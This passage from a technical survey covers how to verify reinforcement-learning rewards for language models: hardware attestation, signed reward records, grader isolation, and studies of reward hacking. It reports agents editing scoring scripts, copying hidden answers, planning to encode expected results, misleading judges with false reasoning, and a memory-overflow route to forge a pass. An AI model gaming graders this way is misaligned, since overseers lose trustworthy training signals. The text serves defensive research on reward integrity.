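Chantasantitam and colleagues summarise the overhead as under 11% for common operations, although one evaluation reached 11.2% and one 50-prompt session reached 11.4%. These percentages give the extra time as a share of the longer, attested run. As a share of the normal run, the two higher figures are 12.6% and 12.8%. The normal run was already inside a TDX machine, so none of these figures include the overhead of confidential computing itself.

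Chantasantitam and colleagues modelled the protocol in Tamarin, which searches for attacks on protocols much as ProVerif does, and found that all their security goals held. The model treats the virtual machine and its GPU as a single trusted unit, so it does not cover a host that reassigns the GPU during a job. It also covers only the messages between the parties, so a mistake in the software that computes the hashes could still produce a false record. The researchers exclude denial of service, side channels and physical attacks, including swapping the GPU. They leave training across several machines to future work, which is a serious gap for large reward models and an even more serious one for large trainers.

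As with audits, a developer could also repeat a grading job and keep only the report with the best score. For single answers, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that the verifier publish nonces that expire, or ask for a whole session so that earlier answers are visible. In training, the sequence number can do much to prevent this selection, because the trainer should accept only one record for each attempt at a prompt, such as attempt 3 of prompt 40.

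### Scoring with a hidden grader

Two other designs attest a score while keeping the scorer or its test data secret. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), which is separate from Imamura's similarly named proposal, runs safety benchmarks inside a TEE. The model's owner and the auditor each send encrypted files to the TEE, so neither sees the other's. The report binds hashes of the model, the audit code and the test data to one overall result, which goes into a public log. When somebody later uses the model, a new report can link the prompt and the answer to that audit result.

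The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, in an Amazon Web Services enclave without a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for an uncompressed copy on a GPU. The cost per 100,000 tokens was $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a comparable processor outside it and $0.12 on the GPU. Running without a GPU therefore raised the cost about 22-fold, while the enclave roughly doubled it again. Newer confidential hardware supports GPUs, so the larger increase is avoidable. The published protocols also lack replay protection, so a grader that copied them directly could accept an old result as a new one.

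For training, the larger difference is that an audit produces one result for a whole benchmark, while a trainer needs evidence for every attempt. A report that a model answered 51.4% of questions correctly does not show which ones.

Schnabl and colleagues also attest the compression step, so an outsider can confirm that a compressed model came from a particular original. A developer could use this to link the reward model it tested to the smaller version it runs. The link would not show that the two models give the same scores. When Liao and colleagues converted reward models to the whole-number arithmetic their proofs require, the converted model reversed the original's preference in 1 to 6.5% of comparisons.

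Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a record for each individual score. A public agency uses a language model to help assess grant applications. It wants to hide the model and the scoring rubric from applicants, who might otherwise write to please the model, but an appeals board must be able to check what happened. The TEE signs a bundle for each application with a key that it creates for that session and certifies in its attestation report. The bundle contains:

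- a hash of the file that the applicant submitted
- a hash of the cleaned-up text, without hidden instructions or formatting
- a hash of the full model input, including the rubric
- the assessment and its hash
- a measurement of the model and rubric, with the attestation report
- a timestamp from an outside service

An auditor can compare the measurement with values that the agency signed and published when it adopted the policy. This is close to what a signed reward record would need, and a developer could keep its tests and reward model secret in the same way. But the cleaning happens outside the TEE, so the report does not show that the cleaned text came from the original file. To check that, an auditor has to repeat the cleaning and compare hashes. The software that copies the patch out of the sandbox in the calendar task leaves a similar gap. Bicakci describes a design and does not measure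 its speed or cost.

### How close live training comes

No published system appears to attest individual rewards during a live reinforcement-learning run. Some systems produce strong evidence about each reward but are too slow for live use. Others run live but check rewards only loosely.

The system from Liao and colleagues is the closest match for the reward record. It binds each score to hashes of the prompt and response, a nonce, the model's weights and the numerical settings. It uses a cryptographic proof, which removes the need to trust a chip maker. Producing one proof took from 49.8 seconds for a 1-billion-parameter reward model to 206.1 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter one with longer inputs. At those speeds, one machine would take between 9 and 39 days to prove the 16,384 rewards in the example. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) presents TEEs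 as a computationally efficient alternative to such proofs. The proof also covers only the computation after the text has become numbers inside the model, so it does not establish that those numbers came from the hashed prompt and response.

Liao and colleagues intend their proofs for later audits and payment disputes. A trainer could combine them with a hash tree by publishing the root first and then letting an auditor pick 16 rewards at random. At 206.1 seconds each, the proofs would take 55 minutes. If 1% of the rewards were falsified, the auditor would have about a 15% chance of catching it in one step. Over 50 steps, the chance of missing it every time would fall to about 0.03%. The trainer must publish the root before it learns the auditor's choices, or it could compute only those 16 rewards honestly.

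Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model with help from volunteers' computers, which they did not trust. The volunteers' machines generated the answers and also ran the model's code against unit tests, while trusted central machines updated the weights. Several checks protected the run:

- Each machine stored compact fingerprints of the model's internal values at every 32nd token. A validator could recompute those values up to 100 times faster than the machine had generated the text, and could detect a different or compressed model. Making the fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%.
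- A formula based on the machine's address, the training step and its number of submissions chose the tasks, so no machine could pick easy ones.
- Rewards and advantages had to fall within set limits.

The fingerprints are good evidence for the checkpoint field, which a grader cannot check by itself, but the evidence for the reward is much weaker. A machine that falsely reported a 1 for a wrong answer would pass the limit check, because 1 is a permitted value. Validators could rerun a unit test or a mathematical check with little computation, but Jaghouar and colleagues do not list this among their checks. In Templar Research's *grail-v0*, outside machines also generate attempts, validators check them and a central trainer updates the model.

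### Dropped, repeated and reweighted rewards

Even if every reward record is genuine, the trainer can misapply the rewards. Suppose four attempts at the calendar task earn 1, 1, 0 and 0. The first is correct, and the second treats every fourth year as a leap year, an error the tests miss. The advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. If somebody makes the trainer read the second record twice and skip the first, the rewards are still 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages do not change. The flawed patch gets twice the reinforcement and the correct one gets none, although every signature is valid.

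The trainer can detect this by checking sequence numbers, because one number appears twice and another is missing. If the grader numbered patches as they arrived, somebody could discard a patch on its way to the grader without leaving a gap, so the software that hands out the tasks should assign all 16,384 numbers in advance. The trainer can then also detect records missing from the end of the list.

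Some attempts get no score because a sandbox crashes. The grader, or whichever program detected the crash, should sign a record for that attempt with the reason and no score. An auditor can then count the crashes and check whether they occur mostly with one kind of answer. Trainers also omit some groups deliberately, for instance when all the rewards are equal. The rule for omitting them should be in approved code, so that an auditor can apply it to the records and get the same list of omitted groups.

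Sequence numbers do not help if the model's server generates 32 outputs for a prompt and submits only the best 16. All 16 sequence numbers are present and every score is correct, but the model appears more successful than it is. Detecting this requires evidence from the server about everything it generated.

Reweighting also leaves the records intact. A setting in the trainer could triple the weight of short answers, and the model would learn to be brief even though no reward had changed. Changes to the advantage formula, the limit on how far one step may move the model, or any penalty the trainer subtracts after grading could also affect training without altering the records. The only evidence about these settings comes from the optimizer, the part of the trainer that turns rewards into changes to the model's weights.

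### Attesting the optimizer

A trainer in a TEE could produce a record for each update, containing the root of the reward tree and hashes of the starting weights, the optimizer's code and settings, and the new weights. Each record's starting weights should match the previous record's new weights. A regulator could then compare the last record's hash of the new weights with a hash of the released model. PAL*M already attests fine-tuning in roughly this form, with one report covering the original model, the dataset, the settings and the resulting model.

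Hashing the weights after every step may be too slow, since a 140-gigabyte model takes over a minute to hash. As long as the weights stay in protected memory, the trainer can limit hashing to the start and end of training and whenever it saves or loads a copy. It must still record the root of the reward tree at every step.

The trainer also has to confirm that it read the rewards covered by that root. If it loads the whole batch into protected memory, it can check the batch once. If the records stay on the host's disk, it could use the multiset hash, which would reveal a dropped or repeated record even when the reading order is random. At the roughly 2.4 milliseconds per record that Chantasantitam and colleagues measured, 16,384 records would take about 40 seconds. If the trainer goes over the batch more than once, as many do, the expected product has to include each record once per pass.

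*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that developers could use if their GPUs have no confidential mode. The method is meant to prove that a developer trained a model with differential privacy, which limits each person's influence on the model and adds random noise. The weights, the optimizer and the source of randomness stay in a TEE on the main processor. An ordinary GPU computes the gradients, which indicate how to change each weight, and the TEE recomputes some of them at random to catch cheating. This made training language models 4.4 to 14.9% slower, whereas running everything in the processor's TEE took 8 to 9.2 times as long.

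Random checks catch frequent cheating more reliably than rare cheating. If the TEE checked one step in ten, it would have about a 0.5% chance of missing all of 50 falsified steps, but a 35% chance of missing all of ten. Ge and colleagues found that fewer than 50 falsified steps brought little benefit in the attacks they tried, but they do not claim this holds for every attack. Their result also depends partly on differential privacy, which caps the size of each example's gradient. Ordinary reinforcement learning may not have such a cap, so a few falsified steps could do more damage.

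The recomputed gradients never match exactly, because CPUs and GPUs round numbers differently, so the TEE has to tolerate small differences. Someone who controls the GPU could hide small changes within that tolerance at every step. Ge and colleagues therefore limit the running total of the differences across the steps they check. A developer who adapted the method to reward-based training would have to reset that limit for its own model and hardware, making it loose enough to accept honest work but tight enough to prevent somebody from gradually steering the model.

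## What approved code leaves unproved

Suppose a developer has implemented everything described so far. The grading machine sends a valid attestation report, the grader runs in a TEE and signs a record of each score, and the trainer attests its updates. A patch for the calendar task receives a 1. Concluding from this that the patch deserved its 1 requires all six claims about the reward to be true.

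| Claim | What has to be true here | Evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded-code | The approved grader loaded. | Attestation report and reference values | Files that nobody measured |
| Execution | Nothing altered the grader before it scored the patch. | Memory protection in the TEE | A patch or log that exploits a bug in the grader |
| Binding | The 1 belongs to this patch. | Signed reward record | Labels the grader cannot check, such as the model checkpoint |
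| Use | The update used this 1. | Attested trainer | Any training steps that nobody attested |
| Truthfulness | The inputs describe what happened. | None, unless the grader observed the events itself | Almost everything |
| Adequacy | A patch that earns a 1 does what the designers wanted. | None | Everything |

Strong evidence for one claim cannot make up for weak evidence for another. If the developer is 99% sure of each of the first five claims and 90% sure that the tests are adequate, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all six hold is about 86%. If better hardware raised each 99% to 99.9%, that chance would still be just under 90%.

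*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes a measurement as "identity, not behavior". If the measured code contains a backdoor, the processor will still sign the measurement.

### What can change after launch

In a typical SEV-SNP setup, the launch measurement covers the firmware, the kernel and its options, a small initial file system and the processor's starting state. Asad and colleagues point out that it excludes file systems on disk, code that the machine downloads later, and any change made while the machine is running. As Imamura notes, operators usually rely on the kernel to measure files that load later, but a program can still be corrupted in memory after its file has loaded correctly.

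A TEE prevents the host from writing to the grader's memory, but the grader can still overwrite its own. Suppose it copies the model's command log into a space meant for 10,000 characters without checking the length. A longer log spills into the neighbouring memory, which holds the number of failed tests, and a carefully written one could set that number to 0. The processor allows this because the write comes from the grader. The grader's code has not changed, so hashing it again would not reveal the attack. Python checks lengths automatically, but many of the libraries it depends on are written in languages that do not.

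If such an attack happens after the grader has requested its attestation report, the report describes the grader as it was before the attack. Asad and colleagues warn that if the attack happens before the request, the attacker could make the protected machine put the attacker's own key in the report. A trainer that checked the report would then accept any reward signed with that key.

*SoK* (2024), a survey of run-time integrity, describes two methods for attesting running programs. Control-flow attestation records the path a program takes through its code, and data-flow attestation tracks how data moves through it. A control-flow check could miss the log attack, because a grader that wrongly finds no failed tests follows the same path as one that scores a perfect patch.

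### Measuring every input

Huang, Kao and colleagues observe that attacks on a program's memory begin with a write that its user did not intend. Their system, *EXIA*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, therefore measures everything that enters the protected program from outside.

Their model treats the program as a state machine, in which the current state and the next input determine the next state. A verifier that knows the starting state and every input, in order, can therefore conclude that the program reached the state the approved code should have produced. In the calendar task, the starting state is the grader with its tests loaded, and the inputs are the patch, the command log and the reward model's score.

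The launch measurement identifies the starting state. For the inputs, EXIA keeps a running hash:

*new hash = H(old hash, new input)*

Adding, dropping or reordering an input changes the final hash, as with the TPM's extend rule. A component with higher privileges than the grader hashes each input before passing it on, using memory the host cannot change. An input that takes over the grader is therefore already in the hash, and the compromised grader cannot remove it. EXIA leaves out interrupts that only pause the program because they do not change its state, so the verifier does not need to know when they happened.

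After the run, the user applies the same hash function to the inputs they meant to send. If the host added an oversized log, the two hashes differ and the user rejects the result.

Training a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 took only 0.47% longer with EXIA. But this test used a small Shakespeare dataset and ran on an emulated version of Penglai, a TEE for RISC-V processors, so it is weak evidence about the overhead on a real training cluster. Huang and colleagues tested two small image classifiers on real AMD hardware. For one, the overhead fell from 18.3% when classifying one image at a time to 1.16% with batches of 128.

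The AMD version took 1.51 milliseconds to hash each 4-kilobyte page. A patch and log totalling 200 kilobytes would take about 76 milliseconds, which is acceptable for most graders. At that speed, the 140-gigabyte reward model would take more than 14 hours, so a developer would need a faster method for the weights.

A bigger problem for rewards is that EXIA currently works only when the verifier already knows the inputs. Huang and colleagues have in mind public training datasets, which anyone can hash, and private queries, which users check themselves. A reward's main input is output the model has just written, so the verifier wouldn't already know it.

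The trainer has a copy of each patch, so it could compute the expected hash. A match would show that the host delivered the right patch and added nothing. However, EXIA's security proof also assumes that the expected inputs are benign, and a trainer cannot assume that about the output of a model that may have learned to attack its grader. If the patch exploits a bug in the grader, the hashes will match even though the grader has been compromised. Huang and colleagues treat bugs triggered by legitimate inputs as reliability problems, such as crashes, but in a grader the same kind of bug could change a reward from 0 to 1.

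An outside auditor would also need complete copies of the inputs, which means 16,384 patches and logs for each step in the earlier example. Keeping them still has some value. If engineers later find that a certain kind of log triggers a bug, they can search the stored inputs for it, use the hashes to confirm that nobody has altered them, and grade the affected patches again.

A developer can limit the damage by starting a clean grader for every attempt. *Sandman* (2026), a sandbox service for production reinforcement learning, runs each test suite in a separate grading environment that is fresh by default. A patch that took over its environment could falsify its own score, but its access would not carry over to the next environment.

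### Authentic inputs that are false

An uncompromised grader can still give the wrong score if its inputs are false. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) explains that a proof of execution can authenticate a sensor reading only from the moment it becomes digital. If somebody holds a lighter to a thermometer, the device produces an authentic record of the wrong room temperature.

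An attested grader has the same limitation. It will hash, score and sign a log of commands that never ran, an edited screenshot, or a rating from a person who did not read the answers. The resulting record correctly identifies what the grader received, but does not show whether that input was trustworthy.

Suppose the calendar task's tests run in the model's own sandbox and write their results to a file. The attested grader reads the file and returns a reward of 1 if it lists no failures. A model that can change the file could report 40 passes without fixing the calendar. The approved grader would still load, run unaltered and bind the reward to the exact file it read, so the first four claims could all be true even though the reward is wrong.

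Inspecting the sandbox from inside is unreliable. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), a team of agents shares administrator access to a sandbox and can rewrite almost any file there, including the system's own tools. A check that uses those tools may be running altered copies, and a checker brought in from outside would still run under a shell that the agents control. The developers therefore trust nothing inside the sandbox. They keep reference answers on a server outside it, and build and grade work there too.

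Now suppose the grader takes only the patch and runs the tests itself, as in the original set-up. The attested grader observes the results directly, so a false file in the sandbox has no effect. The developer no longer has to trust the model's account of the tests, but does have to isolate the patch from the tests.

Benchmarks for research agents use the same approach. *PaperBench* (2025) asks agents to replicate AI papers. It copies each submission to a new virtual machine and runs the code from a clean start, which separates reproduced results from numbers the agent typed in. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) covers 93 tasks in fields such as photonics and chemistry. Before grading, it deletes the agent's generated outputs and reruns the submitted code without network access. It accepts only the newly generated files as evidence, though the agent's report may explain them.

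### How far recomputing helps

Recomputing works especially well for formal proofs. *AutoformBench* (2026) grades Lean proofs by copying only the agent's submission into a clean workspace. The theorem's statement, the definitions and the list of permitted assumptions all come from a trusted copy. A second, independent program then rechecks every accepted proof. The checker can decide whether a proof is valid without relying on anything the agent wrote about its own work. We still have to trust the checkers and whoever wrote the theorem's statement.

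For other work, a rerun may show what a program prints but not whether the program computed it. Baek and Pradel (2026), in *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation*, built an agent that writes scripts to reproduce tables from published papers. Running a script in a fresh container exposed crashes and wrong numbers, but a script that copied the paper's stored results could still pass. During development, one agent planned to hide the expected table in its script in encoded form. In response, Baek and Pradel masked the numbers given to the agent and added a language model to judge each script's method. The result now depends partly on that judge, which can also make mistakes.

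The result of a rerun also depends on the conditions it runs under. A patch might pass with plenty of memory and fail with less, or give a different answer in another time zone. Before grading, Sandman checks settings such as network access, memory, time limit and time zone against the declared ones. A setting stays unverified if nobody declared it or Sandman cannot read it. A developer could include the declared settings in the grader's measured configuration.

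Some inputs describe events that no grader can repeat.

| Input | Can the grader recompute it? | What one still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test results | Yes | Isolation of the patch from the tests |
| Formal proof | Yes | The proof checkers and the theorem's statement |
| Table of research results | Partly | A judge of whether the script did the work |
| Log of the model's commands | No | Whatever recorded the commands |
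| Screenshot of a website | No, if the site has changed | The program that took it, and the site |
| Human rating | No | The rater |

Rerunning the commands in a log could show that they give the listed results, but not that the model ran them during the attempt. Evidence of that has to come from monitoring during the attempt. *Claw-Eval* (2026) combines a trace of the agent's actions, a snapshot of the files afterwards, and logs kept by the services the agent contacted. If an agent says it sent an email, the mail service's log should contain the request. That log is much better evidence than the agent's own account, provided the agent cannot edit it. A developer could also attest the software that keeps the log.

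A grader can have accurate logs and still rely on outdated evidence. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) separates faithfulness to execution from the grounding of evidence. A grader with a perfect record of an agent's search may reward an outdated fact if it checks the answer against an old copy of the web. Even a grader that checks the live web may give credit for work that never happened if its record of the search is false.

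A false statement can also mislead a grader that has the correct evidence. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested nine models as judges of 800 attempts at web tasks. The researchers rewrote the agents' reasoning but kept every action and screenshot unchanged. In one task, an agent had to book a stay from 30 March but clicked on 31 March. A judge failed the attempt at first, then passed it when the rewritten reasoning claimed that the date was correct.

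Rewriting the agent's reasoning raised judges' false positive rates by up to 90%. Invented claims of progress raised GPT-4o's rate by 27 percentage points, and a warning not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the increase to 18. All nine judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. An attestation report would be the same whether the verdict was right or wrong, because in both cases the approved judge scored exactly the text it received. Removing the reasoning from the judge's input would prevent this attack, but the judge would lose information that may help it judge honest attempts.

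For human ratings, a signature can show that a particular account preferred answer A, but not that the person using it read both answers or gave an honest opinion. Asking the same person again produces a new opinion instead of checking the old one. A developer can ask several people and look for disagreement, but this does not help much if they all work too quickly or share the same bias.

### A correctly attested filter that misses unsafe content

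True inputs and an intact grader are not enough if the grader grades inaccurately. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (March 2026) reports measurements for a similar case. A guardrail is software that checks an AI agent's inputs and outputs and blocks those that break its rules. A developer may falsely claim to use one, and users can't tell from the replies.

The proposed system puts an open-source guardrail and a wrapper program in a TEE, which measures both. The developer's private agent loads afterwards and is not measured, but all its messages must pass through the wrapper. For each reply, the TEE signs a report containing the measurement and a hash of the user's message and the reply. A user can compare the measurement with one computed from the public code.

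The researchers tested this on Amazon Web Services with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using GPT-5.1 as its model. In simulated tampering, verification caught all ten single-line changes to the guardrail's code, all 100 changes to a random byte of the report, and all 100 changes to the reply. These are basic checks that the implementation works, since any correct use of hashes and signatures should detect such changes. The tests did not examine whether an attacker could compromise the guardrail while it is running.

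Running in the TEE made the guardrails and the agent 25 to 38% slower.

| Operation | Without a TEE | In a TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Agent's replies in the safety test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
| Fact check with Loki | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Agent's replies in the fact-checking test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |

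Each report took a further 98 milliseconds to produce and 5 to verify. Reply times varied a lot, so the differences between the percentages may not mean much. Expense was a larger drawback than delay, as the machine cost $0.192 an hour, about 18.5 times as much as the small ordinary server that would otherwise have been enough. This was mainly because the enclave has to keep the whole guardrail system in memory.

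Llama Guard's accuracy was much less impressive than the attestation. On unsafe content, it had a precision of 0.59, meaning that 59% of the messages it flagged were unsafe, and a recall of 0.54, meaning that it flagged 54% of the unsafe messages. The F1 score combines the two:

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.56*

At these rates, for every 100 unsafe messages, the filter would catch 54, miss 46, and wrongly flag about 38 safe ones. Each of these decisions, right or wrong, could come with a valid attestation report. The fact checker did somewhat better, with an F1 of 0.76 on false statements and 0.67 on true ones.

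The researchers warn that nobody should interpret or advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. The guardrail makes mistakes. It also has to be public so that users can check its measurement, which lets a malicious developer study it and search for inputs that get past it. The unmeasured agent might also exploit a flaw in the wrapper and run commands inside the enclave. The researchers suggest restricting the agent to prompts that cannot execute as code, and asking users to insist on a guardrail that the wider community considers good practice.

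The test set-up had two other gaps that a developer should avoid in a grader. The enclave called Llama Guard through an outside company's service, so the measurement covered the code that called the model but not the model itself. In the version for chat users, the report covered the reply but not the question. This binding failure would let a developer present an attested "No" as the answer to a different question.

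A reward model with the same accuracy would cause more trouble in training than in a chat, because the model being trained can learn to produce more of the bad answers that the reward model accepts and fewer of those it rejects. Errors in tests have a similar effect. Sandman's developers note that a working sandbox can still host invalid tests, and *Train What You Deploy* (2026) reports that 6.9% of the tasks in one training collection were invalid.

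Arunkumar, Gandhudi and Gangadharan (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, study how models exploit weak graders in tasks where a program can compute the correct reward exactly. They weaken the grader in seven ways, such as checking only the final outcome or using an outdated policy, and train models against each version while the exact grader also scores every attempt. They can then tell real improvement from exploitation of the weak grader, which they could not do from a rising reward alone. They report that tests of the grader by itself, plus a short trial measuring how often its reward reaches the maximum, predict the kind of exploitation that will follow. Few real tasks have an exact grader, but developers can still test a grader on examples whose correct scores they know.

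### Which explanations of a bad score remain

Attestation cannot show that a reward was deserved, but it is still useful for training because it can narrow down the causes of a bad reward. When a patch that is wrong for 1900 earns a 1, weak tests or false inputs could be responsible, but so could other causes. Attestation can rule out several of those other causes if the hardware is sound.

| Possible explanation | Can attestation rule it out? |
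|---|---|
| The machine loaded an old test file without 1900. | Yes, if the measurements cover the file and the old hash is no longer approved |
| An administrator edited the tests in memory. | Yes, if the grader runs in a TEE |
| The 1 belonged to another patch. | Yes, with a signed reward record |
| Somebody changed the score on its way to the trainer. | Yes, if the trainer checks the signature |
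| The patch exploited a bug in the grader. | No |
| The reward model relied on a false log. | No |
| The approved tests never included 1900. | No, but the hash identifies which tests to read |

Suppose an engineer initially sees a 30% chance that somebody tampered with the grader or the score, a 20% chance that a false or malicious input was to blame, and a 50% chance that the tests were weak. If attestation would expose 95% of tampering and every check passes, the chance of tampering falls to about 2%. The chance of weak tests rises to about 70%, so the engineer should read the tests before investigating the administrators.

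With the recorded inputs, the engineer can also rerun the same grader on the same patch and see whether it gives a 1 again. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) automates a similar process for evaluations. It reruns a task's grader on the saved output, compares the result with the recorded score, and identifies the check that decided it. A language model classifies the checks, which helps separate a failure in the work itself from one caused by packaging, such as a file in the wrong place.

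Attestation also makes tests of a grader more useful to outsiders. *Autonomous Research Agents* notes that developers who release a research agent usually publish the model and its training data, but not a reward function that others can run. If a developer did publish its grader, a regulator could test it on patches with known errors. The regulator would still need attested reward records and an attested trainer to know that the results applied to the released model.

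## Separating graders from the model being trained: what experiments show

The model in training has more chances to interfere with its reward than anyone else. It may make thousands of attempts in a single training step, and the update reinforces whatever earned a high score, including any interference that worked. Developers mostly rely on separation to prevent this, by keeping the tests out of the sandbox, running the grader on another machine, and limiting which files the model can change. None of these measures needs a TEE or an attestation report. Several studies from 2026 give evidence of how well they work.

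### Locking the evaluator

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave agents small machine learning tasks, such as predicting credit risk or classifying images. Each agent worked in a folder with the training script, the test data and the script that computed its score. It could raise its score without training a better model by editing the scoring script or letting the training script read the test data.

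The researchers first used a scripted attacker that tried both routes. They ran it 240 times under each of four sets of rules, with the runs split evenly between two language models.

| Rules | Tampering with the evaluator succeeded | Reading test data succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% |
| Score computed with a clean outside copy of the script | 0% | 100% |
| Test data blocked during training | 100% | 0% |
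| Both protections | 0% | 0% |

Each defence blocked only one of the two routes, so the attacker succeeded in every run until both defences were in place. A developer who stores the calendar task's test program safely but leaves a readable copy in the sandbox would have the same problem.

Atinafu and Cohen then ran agents whose prompt asked for a better score and did not suggest cheating. These agents tampered with the evaluator in half of the runs, and the logs contained no attempts to read test data. With the evaluator locked, none of the tampering succeeded. This follows from the design, because the system computes the score from its own copy of the script and ignores any edits the agent makes to the copy in its folder.

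The 50% figure is a poor guide to how often other models would tamper. Any change to the scoring script counted as an attempt, whatever the reason. The rate was exactly half for both language models, and each of two agent set-ups was used in half of the runs, so the same figure would result if one set-up always edited the script and the other never did. Both models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters. The logs could also miss files that an agent opened through a separate program, so the absence of logged attempts to read test data is fairly weak evidence.

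Locking the evaluator increased the median running time by 25 to 31% with these agents. In control runs where the agent made no edits, the full set of protections added only about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute most of the difference to agents that kept making changes, which triggered more evaluations and checks. The slowdown in a training run would therefore depend on the model's behavior as well as the protection itself.

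### Hardening a wider range of models

Thaman tested 13 larger models, the newest from late 2025, on tasks such as searching logs and speeding up programs. The baseline imitated common practice by placing grading scripts and related files near the inputs the agent had to read. The hardened version restricted file access, protected anything the grader relied on, checked individual steps and rejected badly formatted output.

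Hardening reduced the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%. Success on the tasks fell from 83.2% to 82.8%, which could easily be chance. The most effective single measure was protecting the evaluation boundary, which reduced exploits by 41.5%. Restricting file access was second and reduced them by 36.9%. If the same rates applied to a training step with 16,384 attempts, hardening would reduce the number with an exploit from about 1,065 to 131.

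Exploit rates may well be higher in training, because developers tend to choose tasks that the model sometimes fails. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks without adding new opportunities to cheat, and exploit rates rose for all 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.2%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%. The smaller increases could individually be due to chance, but the pattern across models is convincing.

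There is also some evidence that reinforcement learning encourages exploits. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as R1-Zero but relied mainly on supervised training afterwards, used exploits in only 0.6% of runs. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

### Seven conditions for a sound boundary

A developer who says a grader is "isolated" may mean only that the model cannot edit it. Zheng and colleagues divide the problem into seven "integrity dimensions" in BenchShield, their September 2026 system for checking agent evaluations.

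| Dimension | What it requires | How the calendar task could breach it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent cannot see protected information. | The model finds the hidden tests. |
| Authority | The agent cannot control anything that belongs to the grader. | The model changes a file that the test program uses. |
| Handoff | Only declared work reaches the grader. | An undeclared file travels with the patch and affects the tests. |
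| Reward provenance | The score comes from the trusted grader. | The trainer reads the score from a file that the model can edit. |
| Failure handling | A crash, timeout or unreadable result never counts as a pass. | The test program crashes and the grader returns a 1. |
| Release and reset | Feedback and leftover files do not expose protected information or affect later attempts. | An error message names the hidden tests. |
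| Semantic adequacy | Accepted work means what the task's designers intended. | A patch that is wrong for 1900 passes. |

Software can check the first six from records that the host keeps. Semantic adequacy requires a judgement about what the task was for. It resembles the adequacy claim but also covers how the agent reached its answer.

In one evaluation, an agent had to work out which records in a telecom database referred to the same customer. It found the hidden answers online and submitted them in the required format. The isolated grader compared the submission with the correct answers and awarded full marks. Another agent received the same reward for solving the task from the data. In training, both attempts would have had the same advantage, so the update would have reinforced copying as strongly as solving.

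Zheng and colleagues selected 456 agent runs from three public benchmarks, and three people reviewed each one independently. They found reward hacking in 314 runs, or 69%. That figure doesn't measure how often agents cheat, because the researchers chose which runs to include and some of the exploits were elicited on purpose. For example, 48 of the 55 runs chosen from SkillsBench's pool of 23,648 contained hacking. Nobody judged the rest of the pool in the same way, so the true rate is unknown.

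The selected runs are more useful for learning how exploits happen. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%. Agents had usually done some legitimate work by then. A check of the sandbox at the start would therefore miss most of these exploits. A check of the final answer can miss them too, as the telecom case shows.

### Six isolation mechanisms, one at a time

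Zheng and colleagues used the same runs to compare six common forms of isolation. For every recorded exploit, they asked whether each mechanism alone would have made it impossible. The exploits came from 178 task packages (the files that define a task), and a package counted as fixed on a dimension only if the mechanism removed all its exploits on that dimension.

| Mechanism, used alone | Exposure it would remove |
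|---|---|
| Run the grader in a separate environment | 82–95% of exposed packages on each of the first four dimensions |
| Hide the grader's files until grading starts | Most of what a separate environment removes on observation |
| Make task files read-only | About a third on authority |
| Run the agent without administrator rights | About half on observation and authority |
| Restrict system calls and special privileges | 2% |
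| Block network access | 2% |

A separate grading environment was clearly the best single measure, and the only one that removed any exposure on handoff, reward provenance, or release and reset. Some exploits survived because they used a service the agent needed for its task, or because the harmful content was inside the one file the agent was supposed to submit.

No mechanism affected failure handling or semantic adequacy. Both depend on how the grader processes its input, so moving it to another machine makes no difference. A grader that "fails open" by treating a crash as a pass will do so on any machine until the developer fixes the code.

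Isolation can still prevent some attacks that end with a fail-open grader, because the agent often has to breach another boundary first. Zheng and colleagues counted 21 cases where control of the grader's files led to a fail-open result, and 13 where undeclared content in the handoff was the first step towards one. A separate environment would block many of these attacks at the first step, but the faulty code would remain for another attack to use.

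These percentages come from examining old runs, not from rerunning the agents with each mechanism in place, so the comparison doesn't show whether an agent that found one route closed would have looked for another. The 2% figure for blocking network access depends particularly on the sample, since most of the exploits in it were local.

Host records also helped to establish what an agent had done. In a separate test, BenchShield's combination of host records and AI auditors was right in 96% of the cases where it reached a verdict. A language model given only the transcript, the task and the outcome was right in 36%. Of 60 runs with a deliberate exploit, BenchShield identified the exploit in 50, reported only a weakness in the task for two, reached no verdict on eight, and certified none as clean. It wrongly reported an exploit by the agent in three of 50 honest runs on vulnerable tasks.

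The full audit costs $5 to $10 per run, so applying it to all 16,384 attempts in one training step would cost roughly $82,000 to $164,000. The structural checks are more practical for routine use because they need no AI model and finish in under two minutes. A trainer could save the full audit for a random sample and for attempts with suspicious records.

### Separation in live training

*Train What You Deploy* describes the TMax protocol, which its developers used to train agents that work through a command line. Each attempt follows four steps:

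1. The system creates a new sandbox and tests whether the task starts in the right state.
2. If that test fails, the system discards the attempt. Otherwise, the agent starts work.
3. After the agent exits, the system copies a hidden checker into the sandbox, runs it, and deletes it.
4. The attempt earns a reward of 1 if the checker passes and 0 if it does not.

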